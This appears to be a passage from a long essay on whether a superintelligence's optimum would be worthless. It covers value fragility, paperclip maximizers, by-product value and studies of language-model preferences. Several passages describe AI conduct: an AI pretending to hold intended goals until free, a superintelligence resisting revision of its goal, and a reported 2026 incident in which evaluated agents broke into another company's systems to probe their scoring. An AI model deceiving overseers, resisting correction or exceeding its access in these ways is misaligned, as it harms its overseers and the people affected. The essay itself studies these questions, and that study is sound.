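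Compactness holds, for example, if the benefits and costs of the attributes add up separately, another unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount, and the person's return from spending more on an attribute shrinks towards zero. Diminishing returns had the opposite effect in the 90-unit example, where they were in the superintelligence's own score and protected every good that the score included. In the theorem they are in the person's utility, so even enormous gains in revenue can't make up for the collapse of something else.

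A superintelligence might not satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions:

- *The proxy omits an attribute completely.* A goal learned from examples might give everything some weight, and the theorem doesn't cover wrong weights.
- *The proxy always rises with more of what it includes.* A goal that levels off, such as wanting a million paperclips and no more, is not covered.
- *More of one attribute always means less room for the others.* This fails if some goods help to produce others.
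- *An omitted attribute can fall far enough.* The amount of knowledge in the universe can't be less than zero. If the same is true of everything else the proxy omits, the result may be an empty world, but not an arbitrarily terrible one.
- *The robot pushes the proxy to its limit, and nobody changes the proxy.* A superintelligent singleton would probably come closer to this than any present system.

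Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid this problem. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the proxy otherwise matches the person's utility, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in that utility. This is difficult because the robot has to avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current state of the world. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how fast the person can react. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Combining the two approaches can lead to the best possible state. But the robot must let the person revise its goal, and a superintelligence with the wrong goal would normally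 have a reason to prevent that.

### Would a trained system omit anything?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples show only what happens when someone sets a component of value to zero. By that standard, human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But children drawing from memory make that kind of mistake, and systems that learn from photographs hardly ever do. Grace displayed eight computer-generated faces that she had not specially selected, and said that almost none from that source were blatantly unusual, though she once saw one made of neon green goo.

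She thinks forgetting boredom is likewise a mistake people make when they try to write down human values from memory, which she guesses was closer to the plan in 2009. A system that learned our values as well as these systems learn faces might carry them out better than we do. If she is right, we should expect wrong weights and slightly distorted concepts, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would not apply.

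Defenders of fragility reply that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas a superintelligence would look for the world that scores highest. The image that a face-recognising network rated most face-like, out of all possible images, might well look nothing like a person. This is the extremal Goodhart argument again, and it is a good reply if a superintelligence would search for the highest score. But perhaps it wouldn't, just as someone who wants a close friend doesn't normally search for whatever would most strongly trigger their idea of friendship.

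Faces are also unusually easy to check because almost anyone can spot a bad one at a glance. The people training the system can therefore correct its mistakes. They are much worse at judging an unfamiliar civilisation, so a system that learned from their judgements could come to favour worlds that look wonderful to a human observer but are awful to live in.

Image generators have improved a great deal since 2022, many of them using a newer method called diffusion, which strengthens Grace's case that machines can learn complicated concepts from examples. Her other point remains open, because good samples don't show what happens when a system optimises hard against a learned score. Experiments on trained models have found that heavy optimisation can make true performance worse.

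Grace allows that a trained system's values could differ from the intended ones in two ways. With limited data, the system will learn a slightly wrong function. It might also develop a quite different goal and pretend to have the intended one until it is free to act, in which case its values could be almost anything. If developers avoid this deception, she finds it plausible that the difference will be very small.

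She also says she doesn't know how to describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic. Would it be a moral disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or cared a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example, adapted here with different dates, of two civilisations in the year 2100 that agree completely about what makes any given year good. One counts all years equally, while the other gives each year 2 per cent less weight than the year before. The discounting civilisation would give up half a unit of value in every year from 2300 onwards to gain one unit next year. If the future lasts a million years, it would lose about 500,000 units through this trade.

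An AI that learned from human behaviour could easily pick up a discount of this kind, since people are often impatient. The difference is slight in the sense that it changes one number and leaves every value in place, even though the discounting civilisation gives a year a century away only about 13 per cent of the weight it gives the present year.

### Are people's values fragile relative to one another?

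The extremal Goodhart argument applies to any two agents whose values differ, including two humans, so Carlsmith asks what it implies about people. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with spending one's life in a machine that provides perfect illusions. If they still thought so after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be paperclip maximizers relative to him.

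Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups often share similar habits of thought and even the same blogs, yet one group's ideal is a universe full of bliss and the other's is an empty one. Classical utilitarians might themselves split over the exact definition of pleasure, each faction wanting to fill the galaxies with a slightly different kind of pleasure. Egoists differ more simply, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

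Some hope that people would converge on the same values if they thought for long enough. Yudkowsky gives a reason to doubt that an AI would do so. Failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a utility function that is right on the training cases and wrong elsewhere. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans, since people also start from a tangle of impulses and work out their values as they go. He calls convergence among humans a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

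The argument implies that none of us should trust anyone else with the future, or even our own later selves, since reading a book might change us slightly. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips.

Grace treats the same observation as reassuring. She argues that human values span a region, and that one person might end up at different places in it depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than having some other human in charge. She admits that this could still be a huge loss compared with a future shaped by one's own values.

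The fact that people with different values live together fairly well can't settle the matter, because none of them has ever had the power to rearrange galaxies. Carlsmith says that checks and balances exist partly so that we never have to find out what each of us would do with such power.

The 90-unit example suggests why most people might still pass the test. They disagree widely about how much weight to give happiness, knowledge and friendship, but few give any of them zero weight, and few think that a billion identical pleasures are a billion times as good as one. In the example, getting only the weights wrong left 79 per cent of the value intact. Utilitarians are the main exception, because many of them value only one thing, and value it linearly.

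### Which theories of value make near-best futures rare?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* starts from the best futures and examines how large a target they are. They call a theory "fussy" if very few of the futures that might arise without a special effort to aim at the best would achieve even half of the best feasible value, and "easygoing" if many would.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives in peace and freedom, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals suffer very little. They argue that a single flaw, which need not bother the people living there, could still keep this future from reaching most of its potential. For example, a larger population might have been far better, or the citizens might own conscious digital minds and treat them as software, or they might have banned the most valuable experiences as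 unnatural.

In a simple model from the *Better Futures* series (MacAskill 2025), the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, about 7 per cent as much.

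*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake that the model lets the factors range only from 0 to 1, because a future could easily be worse than nothing. The model also assumes the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make good decisions about other things too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth one sixth, more than five times as much as under independence.

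Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on this model. They sort theories by how value grows as a civilisation uses more resources.

| How value adds up | Fussy or easygoing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Fussy | A civilisation must use almost everything within reach, and use it in almost exactly the best way |
| With an upper limit on the value of the whole universe | Fussy | The universe is so large that our part barely moves the total, and a small stretch of a curve is almost straight |
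| With an upper limit on the value that humanity adds, counting good and bad things separately | Fussy | A minute share of bad things is enough to spoil the total |
| With the same limit, but subtracting the bad things from the good first | Easygoing | A large surplus of good things gets close to the limit even if many bad things remain |

To explain the third row, suppose that a happy society around one star gets halfway to the upper limit, and that bad things count as heavily as good ones. Misery around one star then gets halfway to the corresponding lower limit. If a civilisation spread across all 10^22 stars within reach had misery around just one of them, its total would be below half of the maximum, even if it were superb everywhere else.

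The easygoing theory avoids this but has an odd implication. If good and bad things exactly cancelled out across vast numbers of galaxies, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into one that achieves most of the value possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe, and conclude that most plausible theories are fussy.

On the proportional theory, the result depends on the assumption that the best use of resources is much better than nearly all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this partly because people report that their best experiences are far better than the rest. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what a civilisation could do with a galaxy, but the large number of possible uses makes the assumption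 reasonable.

If value is proportional to resources, a superintelligence that chose a slightly wrong kind of happy mind and repeated it everywhere could lose most of the achievable value. If value instead has a low enough upper limit, the superintelligence could make up for poor choices by using more galaxies, so long as bad things remained rare enough. But a future that misses half of the achievable value can still be marvellous, so *No Easy Eutopia* supports the "tiny fraction" version of the claim much better than the "near-null" one.

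A narrow target is not necessarily hard to hit. *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's sequel, makes a comparison with powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them. Those engineers could learn from crashes, but the makers of a superintelligence that became a singleton might not get a second attempt.

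## Whether a worthless goal could still produce a valuable world

To fill galaxies with paperclips, a paperclip maximizer would first have to build mines, spacecraft and power stations and do a great deal of science, and some of the machines doing this work might have lives worth living. The value of those lives would be by-product value, which is value that an agent produces without aiming at it. If there were enough of it, a superintelligence pursuing a worthless goal could still produce a fairly good future.

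The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, suspects that a world devoted to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". Its engineers would search other planets for iron and wonder whether they could make more by fusing lighter elements. Creative work might require play and art. If the machines ran different software and the best versions spread, they might form lasting partnerships and develop something like friendship or hatred. Arun compares this with evolution, which in effect selected only for reproduction but led to music and science.

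But evolution is slow to remove what no longer helps. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but most of us don't because our evolved desires no longer fit our circumstances. A superintelligence could redesign its workers as soon as it noticed something wasteful about them.

Arun thinks the outcome depends on whether a central controller enforces the goal. Without one, a machine that made slightly smaller clips and used what it saved to copy itself would leave more copies than its neighbours, and clip-making would eventually disappear. If a controller did enforce the goal, the civilisation would be more like a single body, in which some parts would still go rogue, as cancer cells do. A few of these might survive because removing them would take more resources than tolerating them.

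A commenter on *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, an online discussion, doubted that a superintelligence would let even this much happen. It could keep backups of its original values and check every copy against a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. This would catch copying errors, but not a worker that learned something from experience and changed its mind. A few rogue minds could therefore still arise, but they would survive only where the superintelligence failed to find them or didn't bother to remove them.

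### Who might be conscious

People who imagine a valuable paperclip world may be imagining a conscious maximizer, conscious helpers, or conscious beings who remain after the optimum is reached. These possibilities are independent, since a maximizer that isn't conscious could run factories full of conscious helpers, and a conscious maximizer could dismantle itself when the work was finished.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that advanced AIs could easily be conscious. Many people believe octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in both lineages, it can hardly be a rare accident. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and machines could process information in the same way.

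In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess the opposite. The chess computer Deep Blue chose moves by estimating its chance of winning, and replacing that estimate with pleasure and pain would not have made it more efficient. They think a superintelligence could likewise run the universe without consciousness, and could remove its own consciousness if being conscious served no goal. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another page of the supplement, also says that artificial intelligence probably doesn't require consciousness. They present this as a guess, based partly on the experience that researchers who learn more about a mental ability usually find new ways to produce it. Some enthusiasts, for example, once wrongly insisted that copying a human brain neuron by neuron was the only realistic route to AI.

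Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated Barnett in the comments on his argument, gave a more specific reason for doubt. An animal's brain has to learn and act at the same time, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to let one organ do both. In the main method for training neural networks, a separate procedure measures the network's errors and then adjusts it, and the network never receives the measurement as an input. Shah put the chance that some explanation like this is right at about 20 per cent, and said he had made the number up.

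The octopus makes it more plausible that consciousness is a common solution to the problems animals face, but it is weaker evidence about machines designed under other constraints. A paperclip maximizer's helpers are even harder to judge than the controller, because they could range from simple drills to brilliant physicists, and the maximizer would choose each design by how well it did the job.

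### Would a human future be any better?

Barnett's main argument, published in 2024, compares a future shaped by unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that do not share human preferences, with one shaped by humans. He makes the comparison from the standpoint of a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of happiness or satisfied preferences, no matter whose they are. The argument has four main premises:

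1. *It doesn't matter whose preferences they are.* Changing an AI's preferences to match ours does not in itself add any welfare to the universe.
2. *Unaligned AIs may well be conscious.* Even conscious paperclip-makers could take satisfaction in each new clip, much as a person takes satisfaction in a luxury watch.
3. *Most people don't aim at total welfare.* They spend their money mainly on themselves and their families. They rarely want to create happy beings for their own sake, and they breed vast numbers of animals to eat.
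4. *Unaligned AIs may care about welfare as much as we do, or more.* They will probably learn from human writing, so they will share many of our moral concepts, and they might lack some of the intuitions that make people reject utilitarianism.

Barnett concludes that making AIs share human preferences has unclear, perhaps roughly neutral, value for a total utilitarian. He puts the chance that such work does more harm than good by that standard above 30 per cent. He does not extend this conclusion to other moral views, and anyone who cares about the people alive today has an obvious reason to want AIs that won't kill them.

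The third premise is a useful corrective to comparing an AI future with a human one in which wise people create the best lives they can. Humans who kept control might spend mostly on things like bigger houses. If most minds in either future existed only to produce goods, the number that were conscious would depend on the cheapest way to produce those goods, and the two futures might be similar.

The fourth premise separates Barnett's AIs from a paperclip maximizer. He means systems that developers have trained to be helpful and behave in fairly human ways, and he compares them to employees who don't quite share their employer's goals. His argument therefore bears mainly on the forecast about the first superintelligence. An agent that terminally values only paperclips doesn't care about welfare, however much it has read about the subject, so someone defending the value of its universe can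 rely only on the second premise.

Shah disputed the fourth premise with a model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humanity holds 1,000 of them, including his own. An AI that served all of humanity's values equally would give his a weight of one in 1,000. If an unaligned AI held some other random selection, his values would probably not be among them, and their expected weight would be one in a million. Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make Shah dread the next generation of humans, whose values he also doesn't know. Shah replied that he shares far more with future humans than with AIs. He thinks some people are utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and that AIs may have none of these.

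The thousandfold gap in Shah's model comes from treating the AI's values as a random draw. If an AI trained on human writing had an even chance of picking up his values along with 999 others, the gap would shrink to a factor of two. The model still shows that someone who knows a few humans share her values needs positive evidence that AIs would too.

### Value on purpose and value by accident

Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, disagreed with Barnett about where value would come from. On a utilitarian view, Greenblatt expects nearly all of it to come from people who set out to create it. A mind designed to have a wonderful life could contain far more value per unit of computing power than one designed to make goods cheaply.

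Suppose the future contains 1,000 units of resources. In a human future, people spend 1 per cent of them on creating the best lives they can, and the other 99 per cent yields 1 unit of value per unit of resources as a side effect. In an AI future, nobody deliberately spends anything on creating value, and all 1,000 units yield value at the same side-effect rate. The numbers are invented. Each row makes deliberate spending more productive than the row above.

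| Value per unit when someone aims at it | Human future | AI future | AI future as a share of the human one | AI future as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,090 | 1,000 | 92% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,990 | 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10,990 | 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,990 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

If aiming at value makes it only ten times as plentiful, the two futures are almost equally good, as Barnett suspects. If aiming at it makes it a thousand times as plentiful, the 1 per cent that people spend deliberately produces about ten times as much value as everything else combined.

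Nobody knows which row is realistic. Greenblatt said that even two agents both trying to create good experiences could easily differ by a factor of 100 in how much they achieved by each other's standards. If so, an agent that wasn't trying at all could do much worse.

He also gave a reason why the deliberate share might be large. Suppose 10 per cent of people, weighted by wealth, want to use vast amounts of computing to do good, while the rest compete for status. The status-seekers may want land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, and have little use for computing power in distant galaxies. The altruists could then buy most of it cheaply.

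Barnett replied that selfish spending can produce value too. An AI that gives itself an intensely happy experience adds as much happiness as one that gives the same experience to somebody else. Greenblatt agreed that the motive doesn't change the value of an experience, but thought it would affect how many beings existed. Ten billion people who want pleasure for themselves have no reason to create trillions of others to enjoy it. Barnett thought population size supported his side, because a few rich humans might have less total welfare than a huge population of poorer AIs.

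Greenblatt guessed that a future controlled by other humans would be 5 to 20 times less valuable than he would like, and one controlled by unaligned AIs 20 to 100 times less. By these figures, the human future is only about four or five times as good as the AI one, but the AI future has just 1 to 5 per cent of the value that was possible.

Barnett could be right about the comparison without refuting the cosmopolitan claim, as the last column of the table shows. The claim is about how an agent's optimum compares with the best attainable future, and a human future could also fall far short of that. In the third row, the human future reaches only about 1 per cent of the best attainable value.

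Paul Christiano made a related remark in 2018, while discussing when we should be happy to hand the universe to an AI. He thought that even if an AI wanted some kind of object to exist, and these objects turned out to be conscious and to have valuable experiences, there would probably still not be "a morally-relevant amount" of valuable experience, because nobody would be optimising for it.

His example makes a stronger case for by-product value than conscious workers do, because the AI wants the objects themselves and so would keep them. But it would choose their design for some other quality, so it would drop the good experiences if they required any extra resources, just as the maximizer passed over the clip containing a happy mind. If every acceptable design were conscious, the universe could contain an enormous number of mildly pleasant lives. Their total value would be small compared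 with what the same matter could have supported, but large compared with anything on Earth today, so whether it counts as "morally relevant" depends on the comparison.

### Does a maximizer run out of interesting problems?

One writer defended paperclip maximizers in an online exchange by arguing that making paperclips might require endless thought. Some mathematical problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every instance of them. If filling the universe with paperclips depended on such problems, there would always be interesting mathematics left to do, even if the maximizer didn't value it for its own sake.

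A critic answered that a maximizer needs to solve only the particular problem instances it meets, and can often avoid the hard ones. He added that perfect play tends to look dull. Chess endgame databases, which list provably perfect moves, show hardly any of the tactics people love, only baffling moves that happen to win. The video game *Elden Ring* offers even expert players hours of challenges, but a player who exploits a flaw by twitching in place can finish it in under seven minutes. Finding such a trick may be fascinating, but after that the player only has to repeat it.

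The writer conceded that a maximizer's universe would be much less interesting if physics allowed a trick of that kind. He also expected that a maximizer that kept meeting rival civilisations would need to stay intelligent. That would delay the finished state, though a singleton with no rivals in reach would not have this reason to stay intelligent.

Some intelligence might remain at the optimum, since the paperclip maximizer's score depends on how long each clip lasts and something has to maintain the clips. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some very deep kind of thinking might be conscious in its most efficient form, but they doubt that an AI would need to use most of its matter and energy for such thinking.

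A judge who cares about the whole history of the universe will count the builders' happy years even after the builders are gone and nobody remembers them. But suppose workers thrive in each galaxy for a million years, and the galaxy could otherwise have supported the same population for ten billion. The workers' lives then add up to 0.01 per cent of the life the galaxy could have held. A longer construction period would raise that share, but the maximizer would normally want a shorter one, because each year of delay reduces the number of paperclips it can make.

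### A society with nobody to benefit

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes how a civilisation could keep its science and wealth but lose everyone who might enjoy them. In his first scenario, people learn to copy human minds into computers and to separate a mind into modules. A copied person can then pay a specialist module to do her arithmetic. Later she hires one to put her thoughts into words and another to make decisions about her personal life. Those who insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, and competitors gradually replace them.

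The result might contain structures far more clever and intricate than anything alive today, but no being whose welfare matters. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". He compares its parts to companies, which we value only for what they do for people and dissolve without regret when they do nothing for anyone. In his view, the problem would be that the machines had no welfare that matters, not that they had replaced biological humans.

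Bostrom does not predict this outcome. He says that the most efficient arrangement might be a set of abilities about as broad as a human mind, and that we have no strong reason to be confident either way. He also considers whether play and consciousness could survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy peacock can grow one, and dancing or poetry might likewise advertise qualities that are hard to fake. He is sceptical that display would preserve play and consciousness, and it seems even less likely to do so under a singleton, which has no rivals to impress and can inspect its own parts directly.

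Competition drives Bostrom's scenario, and the remedy he discusses is a singleton that controls the direction of evolution. This works only if the singleton values the existence of conscious beings. A paperclip maximizer in sole control would end the competition but could still eliminate consciousness to save energy.

In his second scenario, consciousness survives but most of what makes it worthwhile is lost. The fittest workers might spend their lives on dull, repetitive tasks, improving "the eighth decimal" of some measure of economic output, with no time for friendship, jokes or art. By-product value therefore requires workers who are conscious and also have good lives, and a maximizer would take the quality of their lives into account only as far as it affected their work.

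### Suffering among the workers

A maximizer's workers might suffer, not just live dull lives. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik expects that an AI that took over the Earth would colonise the galaxy and achieve very interesting things in science and engineering, but would not necessarily value preventing the suffering of less powerful creatures. If enough of its robots or internal programs suffered, the outcome could be worse than an empty universe.

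This could happen only if the maximizer's subordinate processes could suffer. Their suffering would also have to be useful, or be a side effect of a useful design, since otherwise the maximizer could save resources by leaving it out. The maximizer would have to lack any reason of its own to prevent the suffering, and the suffering would have to outweigh whatever happiness the same processes felt.

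The easiest condition to satisfy is that the agent has no reason to prevent suffering. An agent that cares only about paperclips cares about pain only when it affects production. Humans probably evolved empathy because they lived among others whose cooperation they needed, and a singleton would not need anyone's cooperation in that way.

Whether suffering would be useful is much less clear. Researchers who study this risk point out that pain appears in a wide range of animals, perhaps because it is the simplest way to make a creature avoid damage. A superintelligence that wanted reliable workers that used few resources might reach the same solution. However, a commenter on Barnett's argument remarked that a worker clever enough to foresee damage would not need such a crude motive. Even people trying very hard to achieve something mostly avoid pain while doing it. But the commenter thought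 that fear and stress might remain useful to clever minds, and could be common in an AI civilisation.

The value of such a world also depends heavily on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If a basic program that registers damage and avoids it can suffer, a maximizer might run an astronomical number of such programs without intending any harm. If suffering requires something rarer, such as a detailed model of oneself, a maximizer might create few minds that suffer, or none.

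The arguments for by-product suffering and by-product happiness rest on much the same assumption, that consciousness helps with the work. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the most efficient minds don't run on pleasure and pain, the finished universe has neither. If they are wrong, there is no general reason to expect happiness to outweigh suffering. Workers motivated by small rewards might have pleasant lives, while workers motivated by the threat of damage might have miserable ones. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness will fear this uncertainty more than a classical utilitarian does.

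If suffering outweighed the good even modestly, the total value would be negative, although the worst futures would probably require someone who aims to cause suffering.

### Is a paperclip universe better than an empty one?

*Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* asks readers to choose between a universe in which everything has died except an intelligent paperclip maximizer and one in which the maximizer has died too. Some chose the maximizer. One liked the idea of paperclips as a memorial to the species that invented them. Another argued that anyone unsure which moral theory is true should give some weight to several, and that a maximizer does fairly well on a few of them. It gets much of what it wants, learns and grows, achieves a great deal in science and engineering, and might enjoy itself if enjoyment helps it make paperclips.

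Others would rather nothing existed than a world run by a paperclip maximizer. Only some theories of value count the maximizer's fulfilled desires in its favour, and one reader pointed out that those theories may also count its unfulfilled desires against it. For example, it might want paperclips in parts of reality it can never reach. Another reader thought a life obsessed with paperclips would not be worth living, even for a mind that wanted it. A maximizer might also run detailed simulations of past people, and these simulated people could suffer.

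The comparison seems to depend most on whether life would arise again in the empty universe. It may return to a dead solar system or appear elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a maximizer's own achievements are worth 1, that a flourishing civilisation would be worth 1,000, and that there is a 1 per cent chance of one arising in the region the maximizer would have taken. The empty universe then has an expected value of 10, compared with 1 for the maximizer's universe, because the maximizer would prevent that civilisation from arising. If life could never arise again, the empty universe would be worth 0, and even a small amount of by-product value would make the maximizer's universe better, provided that its workers did not suffer.

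## Whether the first superintelligence would have such a utility function

Developers don't write a goal into a large language model the way someone can stipulate in a thought experiment that an AI wants paperclips. They start with a neural network, a program with billions of numbers that a procedure called gradient descent adjusts during training. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. They then train it on its own answers, strengthening whatever led to high-scoring answers and weakening whatever led to low-scoring ones. The scores may come from people, other AI systems or automatic checks, such as whether code runs. Developers can see what the finished system does, but they have to infer what it wants, if it wants anything.

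If people build the first superintelligence by similar methods, the forecast depends on what goals such training produces and whether the system would maximize any of them.

### Sweeteners and unintended drives

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with the evolution of human taste. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it left them with a liking for sweetness because the sweet things around them, such as ripe fruit, were rich in energy. Their descendants learned chemistry and invented sucralose, which is much sweeter than sugar, and many people choose it because it provides almost no energy.

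Similarly, a chatbot whose developers reward it when users thank it might acquire a drive for text with certain features that grateful users happen to produce. As long as it can only talk to people, it gets such text by helping them. A superintelligence with the same drive could produce vast quantities of the text itself, without needing any users. Soares's puppet shows are a product of this kind.

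An incident in July 2026 fits the idea that training can leave unintended drives. During a security evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation scored them. Nobody had given them that aim, though training on scores could plausibly encourage it. We can't tell from the incident what the agents would do with unlimited power, since an interest in a scoring program could be a means to almost any goal.

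The comparison with evolution is weak in one respect, because evolution could not foresee sucralose, whereas developers can look for bad substitutes and train against them. If the chatbot began to flatter users to win their thanks, its developers could penalise flattery. But they can penalise only behaviour that the system is already capable of and that they can recognise. The human taste for sweetness caused little trouble while fruit and honey were the sweetest things available.

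People also have many other drives, and hardly anyone who likes sweetener wants a universe full of it. The analogy makes it plausible that a trained system would want something its developers didn't intend, but it doesn't show that the system would want nothing else.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no law by which gradient descent tends to produce a caring mind that wants to stay caring. If forced to give a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness at significantly less than 50 per cent, and the chance that it cares about happy experiences lower still. They wouldn't be shocked to be wrong, because pleasure and consciousness might be crude solutions to problems that many minds face, and gradient descent could plausibly produce them. They would find it much stranger if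 it produced a sense of humour.

### Starting from human writing

More hopeful people point to the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict what people write. They argue that to do this, it has to learn what people mean by a promise, an insult or a fair share, and how different characters would react to each. Later training then has to select an honest and kind character from the many that the network can already imitate, rather than create good values from nothing. Some developers write down the principles they want this character to follow, and train the model to judge its own answers by them.

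A few pages of principles might be enough, because the network has already learned what the words mean. Models trained in this way also give thoughtful answers to moral questions so odd that probably nobody has asked them before, which is hard to explain if they only repeat their training data.

A system that cared only about its score could give the same thoughtful answers if it understood what its raters wanted. A reasonable argument for optimism about present systems is that this explanation is more complicated, since it requires the system to have some other aim as well as an accurate model of human morality. The argument is weaker for a superintelligence, which would need that model anyway to predict people.

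It also matters how much of the finished system comes from human writing. Developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result, and a superintelligence might need far more of this training than present models get. It might also search through millions of plans for the one with the highest score. A considerate character that would reject nearly all harmful plans could still fail to recognise a rare one as harmful, and a thorough search is likely to find that plan.

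### Do language models have utility functions?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a language model contains no single utility function. Its choices might still fit one, and they would if the model could compare any two outcomes and had no circular preferences.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how well the choices of 23 language models fitted a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case the order affected the choice.

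The answers varied from one attempt to the next, so the researchers gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The chance that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)),

where Φ is the standard function that turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If *x* is 1 unit better than *y* and each has a spread of 0.5, the number in the outer brackets is about 1.41, and the model should choose *x* about 92 per cent of the time. If the two averages are equal, it should choose *x* half the time.

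This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that answered by flipping a coin. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, as an agent with a utility function would.

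Because choosing between two sentences is very different from acting on a goal, Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option they gave the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, whereas a strict maximizer would always name it.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, August 2026) reported similar results for the kinds of task that 20 models chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. The models avoided tedious tasks, and preferred technical work to real estate and explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. Nobody could predict from preferences like these how a model would use the resources of a galaxy.

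The preferences that *Utility Engineering* found in language models offer some evidence for both sides. Larger models had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because they learned from overlapping collections of text. Larger models also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by coercion. Both findings fit the view that human writing gives models a common, fairly decent starting point. But GPT-4o also had preferences that OpenAI presumably didn't want. It would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

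Further training can change such rankings. The researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly whose members were based on US census profiles. The model's political bias fell, including on questions it wasn't trained on. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which preferences they wanted to change and could check the result with more questions.

It isn't clear whose preferences these experiments measure. A model that plays a helpful assistant may choose as that character would, and it might choose differently when it plays someone else. Williams (2026) raises a related problem in *Do bots feel bad?* about experiments on whether models have states that work like pleasure and pain. When a model reports that one conversation made it happier than another, it may be judging which conversation was better, or acting out how an assistant would feel.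 Williams argues that existing experiments don't adequately separate these possibilities.

An experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) gives some support to this doubt. Researchers altered the internal activity of OLMo-2-32B to induce a pleasant or unpleasant state while the model "visited" one of two imaginary zones. This affected which zone it later chose, even when the text it had read was identical. But the induced state had just as much effect on its predictions about a person who had never been to either zone. The model seems to have treated the state as a fact about the place, not as a memory of how it had felt there.

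The effect was small after the model learned to copy good answers, and emerged mainly when the model trained on pairs of better and worse ones. Training meant to improve a model's answers can therefore also change what influences its choices. If a superintelligence's preferences belonged to a character it was playing, its utility maximum could depend on which character it was playing when it took control.

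### What gets the highest score

The extremal Goodhart argument concerns the very top of a ranking, and researchers can look for the top of some learned rankings directly.

Many developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers human raters will prefer, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token (a word or fragment of text) in each model's vocabulary, which contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model.

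Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both scored some ordinary words for minority groups very low, probably because those words appeared often in answers that raters had rejected. These low scores are an example of the unintended values Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but the highest-scoring words name things people value, unlike paperclips.

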